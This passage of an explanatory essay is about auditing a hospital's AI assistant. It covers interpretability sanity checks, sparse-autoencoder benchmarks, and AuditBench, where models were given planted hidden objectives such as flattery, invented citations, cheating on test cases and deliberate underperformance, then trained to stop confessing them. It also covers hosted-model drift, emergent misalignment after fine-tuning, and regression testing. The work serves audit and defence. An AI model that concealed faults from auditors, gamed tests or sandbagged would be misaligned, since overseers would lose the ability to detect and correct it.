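Suppose the analysts' probe for a patient's age group is 95% accurate on the assistant and never above 80% on 99 random copies. Then *p* is 1%, and the assistant's training has evidently contributed to the probe's accuracy. If the random copies instead reach 94%, nearly all of that accuracy comes from the words of the question. In probing experiments, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. *The Dead Salmons* still calls it a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all pass.

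Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already applied this idea to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A *saliency map* is input attribution for images, highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to the classification. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the map changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those from properly trained networks.

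Maps from plain gradients changed in both tests. Maps from a popular refinement, guided backpropagation, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the classification. Edge-detection software, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar images. A doctor who judged the maps by eye could easily have accepted one that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

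The randomisation test can itself mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images used. On images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test. In a picture of a single bird, a good map and a useless one may both highlight the bird. Failing the test on one set of images therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. Nobody knows what the correct map would look like, so passing shows only that the map depends on the network.

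### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. All four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed almost all the rare ones. An auditor looking for a feature that signals an excessive dose could therefore miss it, because such a feature would probably be rare.

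Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly random ones on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the part that determines when each feature is active stayed random. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

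The third version nearly matched the normal autoencoders. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. The researchers scored how interpretable the features were by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to guess which passages would activate it. The guesses were 88% accurate for the third version and 90% for a normal autoencoder. The third version also did as well as the normal autoencoders when the researchers swapped feature values to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

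This version learned more than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can get 36% of its squared length from training (1 − 0.8²). The versions with fully frozen parts did worse on some measures. They explained only about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the fact-changing test, where normal autoencoders scored about 0.73. But one of them, with its directions fixed at random, did as well as a normal autoencoder at finding a single feature that identified a concept, such as a profession or a language. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance, much as some parts of the salmon's brain did.

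Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders in general. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) examined the measures directly. He ran SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, five times on one autoencoder, tracked the scores as autoencoders trained, and compared some of the scores with the known truth on artificial data.

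Two of the tests did badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. One, which removes features and checks whether this affects only the intended concept, gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained. The other, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, ranked a perfect autoencoder, given the true features, below 11 of 35 ordinary ones. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version, but even this test was poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders. Only seven of 34 scores could do so with any confidence. Four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, which the artificial data had shown to be a poor guide to whether it has found the right features.

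### Simpler tools on the same job

An autoencoder could be useful even if its features weren't the ones the model computes with. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained ordinary probes on a model's activations and other probes on a few autoencoder features. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on a validation set, then checked whether including the autoencoder probes among the candidates improved the final result.

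With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected autoencoders to do better under harder conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn irrelevant details. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes and wrong labels, but the autoencoders did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

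The researchers also changed the kind of text between training and testing, such as by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Autoencoder probes often performed worse than ordinary ones under these changes. The features' descriptions helped explain one failure, on a task about whether a sentence mentioned a living room. The probe was using eight features, including one for scientific equipment, and it performed slightly better with only the most relevant. Readable features were useful here, but the researchers found that simpler methods could also expose misleading patterns and bad labels in the data.

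In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion when they tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which the team described as very effective and needing little compute. The team then gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Linear probes also use the model's activations, so the result shows one interpretability method outperforming another.

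*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to include it in an answer. It uses 500 sampled concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines fluency, relevance to the request and presence of the concept. An answer that fails completely on any of these gets zero.

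| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
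| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Counting words, without using the model's activations, detected concepts about as well as the better autoencoder method. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be a poor way to control it. None of the methods steered the model as well as prompting did. If the hospital wants every answer to mention the maximum dose, it should first try putting that instruction in the system prompt.

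The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. Those descriptions were often shallow or inaccurate, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to concepts using the tags people had put on online forum posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Autoencoders then performed almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train models to follow instructions. Even if it is unfair, the hospital only needs to know which tool works.

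The improvement also came from labelled examples, and anyone who can supply those already knows what to look for. Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal something nobody had thought to ask about. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes a modest case for continuing to work on them, interpreting the probing results to mean that some future kind of autoencoder may prove useful even if current ones don't.

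### Looking for a fault that somebody planted

Researchers can test whether a method uncovers unexpected behaviour by training a model to misbehave and asking others to find the behaviour without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting its scoring system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found the objective. In another exercise, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

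Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%, and a human team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run as often as they liked. They planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

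The agent could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many automatically written openings for the model to complete as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many automatic attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
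| Chat, and many automatically written first words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's activations. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confession. With the stronger protection, these tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time on these false leads.

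On one of the easier models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about specific laws until the bias appeared. This is the best kind of result for interpretability, because internal evidence led the agent to a question it would otherwise have missed, and ordinary testing confirmed the answer. But the agent did better with two of the automated text tools, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs with each.

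Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find this behavior. One likely reason is that the autoencoder and several other tools read activations from 50 general questions, which didn't indicate that the user worked at Anthropic. A model computes activations only for the text it receives, so a tool that reads them can miss a rare trigger, just as a test can, when the trigger isn't in that text. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked much better because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

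The agent can also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have understood the clue, so the success rates may understate how useful the tools are. They may also overstate it, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are easier to find than those left by a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training.

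### The model's own account

A tester can test a reasoning model's chain of thought in much the same way, without access to the weights. Suppose she asks the assistant 200 questions, then asks them again with an added line such as "A colleague thinks the maximum is 5,000 mg." The hint is a planted cause, so she knows what to look for in the written reasoning.

Suppose 60 answers change to the suggested figure, and the reasoning mentions the colleague in 24 of them. A reader who relied on the reasoning would miss the hint's influence in the other 36. Some answers vary even without the hint, so the tester should also repeat the original questions without it. If two of those answers change to the suggested figure, about 58 of the 60 changes are due to the hint.

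Comparing the answers with and without the hint is a more reliable way to detect the hint's influence than reading the model's explanation, but it works only for influences the tester has thought of. The written reasoning might mention one she hasn't, such as an old figure elsewhere in the patient's record. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which written explanations often failed to match the computation, and notes that many plausible stories can be constructed after the fact to explain the same behaviour.

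AuditBench shows that training can make a model less likely to admit to a planted behaviour without removing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues collected conversations in which a model had confessed, rewrote its replies to remove the confession, and trained the model on the new versions. The models then confessed far less often, but all of them still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. The training used ordinary replies, not chains of thought, but a developer who trained a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could likewise remove signs of a fault without fixing it.

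### What a clean audit is worth

The hospital has good reason to include interpretability among its sources of evidence. A linear probe takes little compute and can monitor every conversation for signs of a problem that the hospital has labelled examples of. Testers can also use an autoencoder to find questions they hadn't considered. Neither method has to be right every time, because the testers can check a lead by questioning the assistant. Checking false leads takes some time, but the testers might find a fault that thousands of randomly chosen questions would have missed.

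The position is different if the audit finds nothing and the supplier offers that as assurance. Suppose one assistant in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit detects 58% of such faults, the best average in AuditBench, without ever raising a false alarm. The chance that an assistant has a fault after a clean audit is then

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

The average success rate across tools was only 22.2% for the models that were hardest to audit, which were trained on conversations and then given the stronger protection against confession. At that rate, a clean audit lowers a 10% chance of a fault to only about 8%. These figures also overstate the audit's value, because AuditBench allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones. An auditor who named ten possible faults in every assistant could score well without being able to tell a faulty assistant from a sound one.

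The hospital could ask the supplier to measure both kinds of error by mutation analysis. This time the supplier would plant faults in some copies of the assistant, leave others unchanged, and give them all to an auditor who didn't know which were which. If she reported faults in the unchanged copies as often as in the faulty ones, her report on the real assistant would not be evidence either way. If she told them apart well, the hospital would have evidence that she could find faults like the planted ones.

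## Do results survive retraining or a changed prompt?

Suppose the hospital finishes testing its assistant in March. In June the supplier replaces the model, adds a sentence to the system prompt and moves the service to cheaper hardware, but the nurses see the same name on the screen. The hospital tested one *configuration* in March, meaning a set of weights with a particular system prompt, tools, settings, software and hardware. The results may also hold for the June configuration, but that claim needs justification.

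Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any claim about a hosted model into two parts. The first is that somebody tested a configuration and found that it had some property. The second is that people who use the model under the same name today reach that configuration. For conventional software, users can check the second part with a *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Users of a hosted model can't make this check because they never receive the file.

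If the supplier changes only something like the colour of the screen, engineers can show that earlier results still hold by reading the code and confirming that the model receives the same tokens. Nobody can read new weights in that way, or work out from the text of a new prompt what the model will do with it, so those changes have to be checked by experiment.

### Updates behind one name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, using a prompt that told them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version answered yes or no without writing out any steps. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

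The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* attributes these results to changed behaviour and finds no evidence of lost ability. Chen and colleagues had at first tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so both seemed to be guessing. Chen and colleagues' set of 1,000 numbers does include composites, and the March version still did far better than the June version on that set. The two results are compatible because the composites were chosen differently. The critics used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised the easy cases, such as even numbers, and called the rest prime.

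Formatting explains part of another decline. Chen and colleagues counted a programming answer as a success only if it ran exactly as written and passed its tests. The June version added text around its code, which could make an answer fail even if the code was correct. The critics accept that this matters to users, because a product that runs the model's output directly would break even if the model had lost no ability.

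OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, so the study doesn't show that a model changed secretly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a closer case, in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

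An outsider can look for such changes by comparing two samples of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, and then calculate

distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

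If both samples come from the same model, the distance between them is close to zero. In the summer of 2024, the test showed that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models had a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes using only one token per request. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities each returned for the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little with server load, so the researchers looked for shifts in the averages. In over four months they found 37 suspected changes, about one per service every 14 months. No provider confirmed any of them, and some may have been hardware changes. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning,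 but it can't show whether a change would matter to users. It also works only with services that return token probabilities, as 23% did on one large marketplace.

None of the suspected changes occurred at OpenAI's 19 services. Yet the codes that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the system behind them varied constantly. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes by sending one fixed prompt with a fixed seed at temperature zero. Even model names that include a date, which developers treat as fixed versions, returned between 37 and 163 different codes each in two months of 2026. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many of the codes reflect server changes at OpenAI that barely affect the answers. A new code is therefore weak evidence of a new model, and an auditor can't use the codes to confirm that nothing has changed.

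A service might also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Passing such a test is limited evidence, since *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions that such a comparison covers only the sampled prompts. A provider that recognised the auditor's prompts could keep answering them with the original model.

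### What fine-tuning can undo

A supplier might fine-tune the assistant on the hospital's own discharge letters to teach it the local abbreviations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model, gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary collections of helpful answers also weakened the refusals, but less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may overwrite the old, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. The models are old, so the size of the effect may differ today, but the supplier can't assume that the assistant will still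 refuse the requests it refused before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves. They called this *emergent misalignment*. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as its content.

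*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three competing explanations of emergent misalignment. Training may strengthen a "persona" that the model already had, the model may infer an intention from the data, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. The best evidence for the persona explanation comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which identified a few directions in a model's activations that were present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These interventions provide much stronger evidence than a correlation would, although strong steering can produce unnatural internal states.

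If the tendency exists beforehand, testers might be able to predict where the damage will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The supplier could use such predictions to choose extra questions, but would still need to run the rest of the test.

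The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Domingues and colleagues note that many studies use fewer than ten to around fifty questions, and that the reported rates of misbehaviour depend on the choice of judge and cut-off. They built a test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, from deception to discrimination, and applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so a supplier who compared only that rate before and after an update could miss a shift from one fault to another. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, which suggests that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always do damage. They trained each combination of model and data only once, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance.

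Domingues and colleagues also cite cases where attempts to fix a model hid the problem. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data or contained some other trigger. A supplier that tries to repair a fault and reruns only the test that exposed it could therefore miss that the fault remains.

### Fewer bits per weight

*Quantisation* makes a large model cheaper to run by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so four-bit quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights.

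Gao and colleagues' test could usually distinguish four-bit and eight-bit versions of Llama and Mistral models from the originals, using 250 short answers to 25 prompts. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit versions from 32-bit ones. The results show that heavy rounding changes the distribution of answers, but they don't show that it makes the answers less accurate. The assistant's accuracy on the hospital's questions might stay at 90% even if it got different questions right, particularly where two tokens had been nearly tied. If the supplier tests a 16-bit model and installs a four-bit one, it still has to test the four-bit version on the hospital's questions.

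### One more line in the system prompt

A change can do harm without altering the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its programming agent in the spring of 2026. One was a line added to the system prompt because the new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on April 16.

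Users had been complaining about the agent since March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests than before. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with one of the lines, and Anthropic withdrew that line on April 20. It doesn't give the number of questions in the test or a margin of error. With many tests, one is likely to show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

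The earlier complaints had other causes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium after tests showed only a slight loss of intelligence. It had also introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug. Testing the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface would not have revealed the faults, because they were in the agent's software and settings.

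Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's system prompt. The hospital has reason to ask its supplier for the same. If the supplier changed the prompt to ask for short answers, the assistant might still give the right maximum dose but stop mentioning that it applies only to adults. A test that checked only the figure would not detect the omission.

### Do probes, features and circuits carry over?

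Suppose the hospital's analysts trained a linear probe on the old model to flag dangerous requests. They would like to reuse it on each new version, because retraining it means collecting activations and fitting it again. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe on each of four *base models*, which had not yet been trained as assistants. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by *distillation*. Distillation here means fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model.

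He scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. On the main test set, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Geometry explains much of this, because a probe that is 30 degrees off still picks up cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, slightly more than this calculation predicts.

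AUC depends only on the ranking of prompts, so if the new model shifted every score upwards, the AUC would stay the same but an alarm set at the old threshold would go off too often. The analysts would at least have to check the threshold. Tsatsos also fed in the prompts as raw text, without the formatting that surrounds a message in a real chat. The probes' faults persisted along with their accuracy. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

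The evidence for sparse autoencoders is more mixed. Tsatsos cites an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B that preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on a small Gemma model. In another study Tsatsos cites, autoencoders from base models rebuilt the chat models' activations 7–8% less accurately, and features activated in different patterns. An analyst who had labelled a feature "maximum dose" would therefore need to check that it still responded to the same passages. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports successful transfer in a language model of a different design, except at the deepest layer tested.

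Pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, can also affect how well an interpretability tool works. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that an autoencoder made for the full Gemma 3 1B model failed to explain 1.1% of the variance in its activations. This rose to 2.4% after the Wanda method removed half the weights. Simply removing the smallest half instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with partly random autoencoders showed that even good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the features mean what they did before.

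Circuits have had less testing of this kind. Tsatsos describes one study of how a model tracks which object has which attribute, which found that the same components did the job after fine-tuning, only more strongly. Another found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a separate mechanism. Fine-tuning seems to preserve much of what a model could already do, but findings about the behaviour the training was meant to change are less safe to reuse. These are often the findings auditors care about, so they should repeat at least a small version of the original experiment on the new model.

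### Regression testing when answers vary

A *regression test* is a test rerun after a change to see whether something that worked has broken. For the dose calculator, any unintended difference between the old and new outputs is a fault. But the assistant's answers differ between runs even when nothing has changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* therefore calls for checks on the distribution of results over repeated runs, and for recorded runs that developers can replay.

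The hospital first needs to know how often the old version gives a different answer when the same question is repeated. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, the same version gave a different answer on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. If a new version's answers differ from the old version's at about that rate, the model may not have changed at all.

Next, the hospital has to choose a sample size. Suppose the old version is right 90% of the time and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 87%. It gives each version its own random sample of *n* questions and asks each question once. For a 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual formula is

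*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.87, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or roughly 1,800 questions per version. If each version answered only 200 questions and they scored 90% and 87%, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about three.

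A paired test gives both versions the same questions, and only the questions on which they differ provide evidence about which is better. If *b* is the share that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong, and *c* is the share where the reverse happens, then

*n* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

All three rows below describe the same fall of three points.

| Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Questions needed |
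|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | about 600 |
| 8% | 5% | about 1,130 |
| 11.7% | 8.7% | about 1,770 |

In the last row, the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed per version, though the hospital still has to write only one set. Random variation between runs limits how much pairing can reduce that number. An assistant that always gets the same 78% of questions right and has a 55% chance on each of the rest will be right in one run and wrong in another on about 11% of questions, so a comparison using one run of each version would need well over 600 questions. Averaging several runs of each question would reduce the number needed.

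These calculations are for detecting a fall in accuracy, and failing to detect one doesn't show that the new version is as good. The hospital should decide in advance how large a loss it would tolerate, and accept the update only if the confidence interval for the change excludes anything worse. If it tolerates three points and the new version is just as accurate, two separate samples of about 1,600 questions each would give the update an 80% chance of passing. If it tolerates only one point, each sample would need about 14,000 questions for the same chance. The hospital should also keep comparing new versions with the one it first approved, because ten updates that each lowered accuracy by a tolerable one point would take it from 90% to 80%.

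An average can't establish that the model still follows the rule about maximum doses. If the old version gave no excessive dose in 3,000 questions, the limit of one in a thousand applied to that version. Under Littlewood's cautious principle, the count starts again after a change. The hospital can't repeat every test every week, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest using a cheap monitor to decide when a fuller investigation is needed. A planned update should trigger that investigation whether or not the monitor detects a change.

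### When the law requires another test

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must show through a *conformity assessment* that the systems meet its requirements. They must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them from the start and described them in the technical file.

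If the assistant is a high-risk system, an unplanned round of fine-tuning could therefore require a new assessment once those duties apply. But the supplier may have to run a regression test on the new version to find out whether the fine-tuning has affected compliance, and so whether the law requires more. Ristea and Mavroudis also point out that rules of this kind assume an audit remains informative until somebody declares a change. A supplier that rents its model may not know that the model has changed.

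The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application if the device passes the tests. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. If the assistant were a medical device, its plan might allow retraining on new questions from the wards, provided that a paired test ruled out a loss of more than one point and the assistant gave no excessive dose on 3,000 fresh questions.
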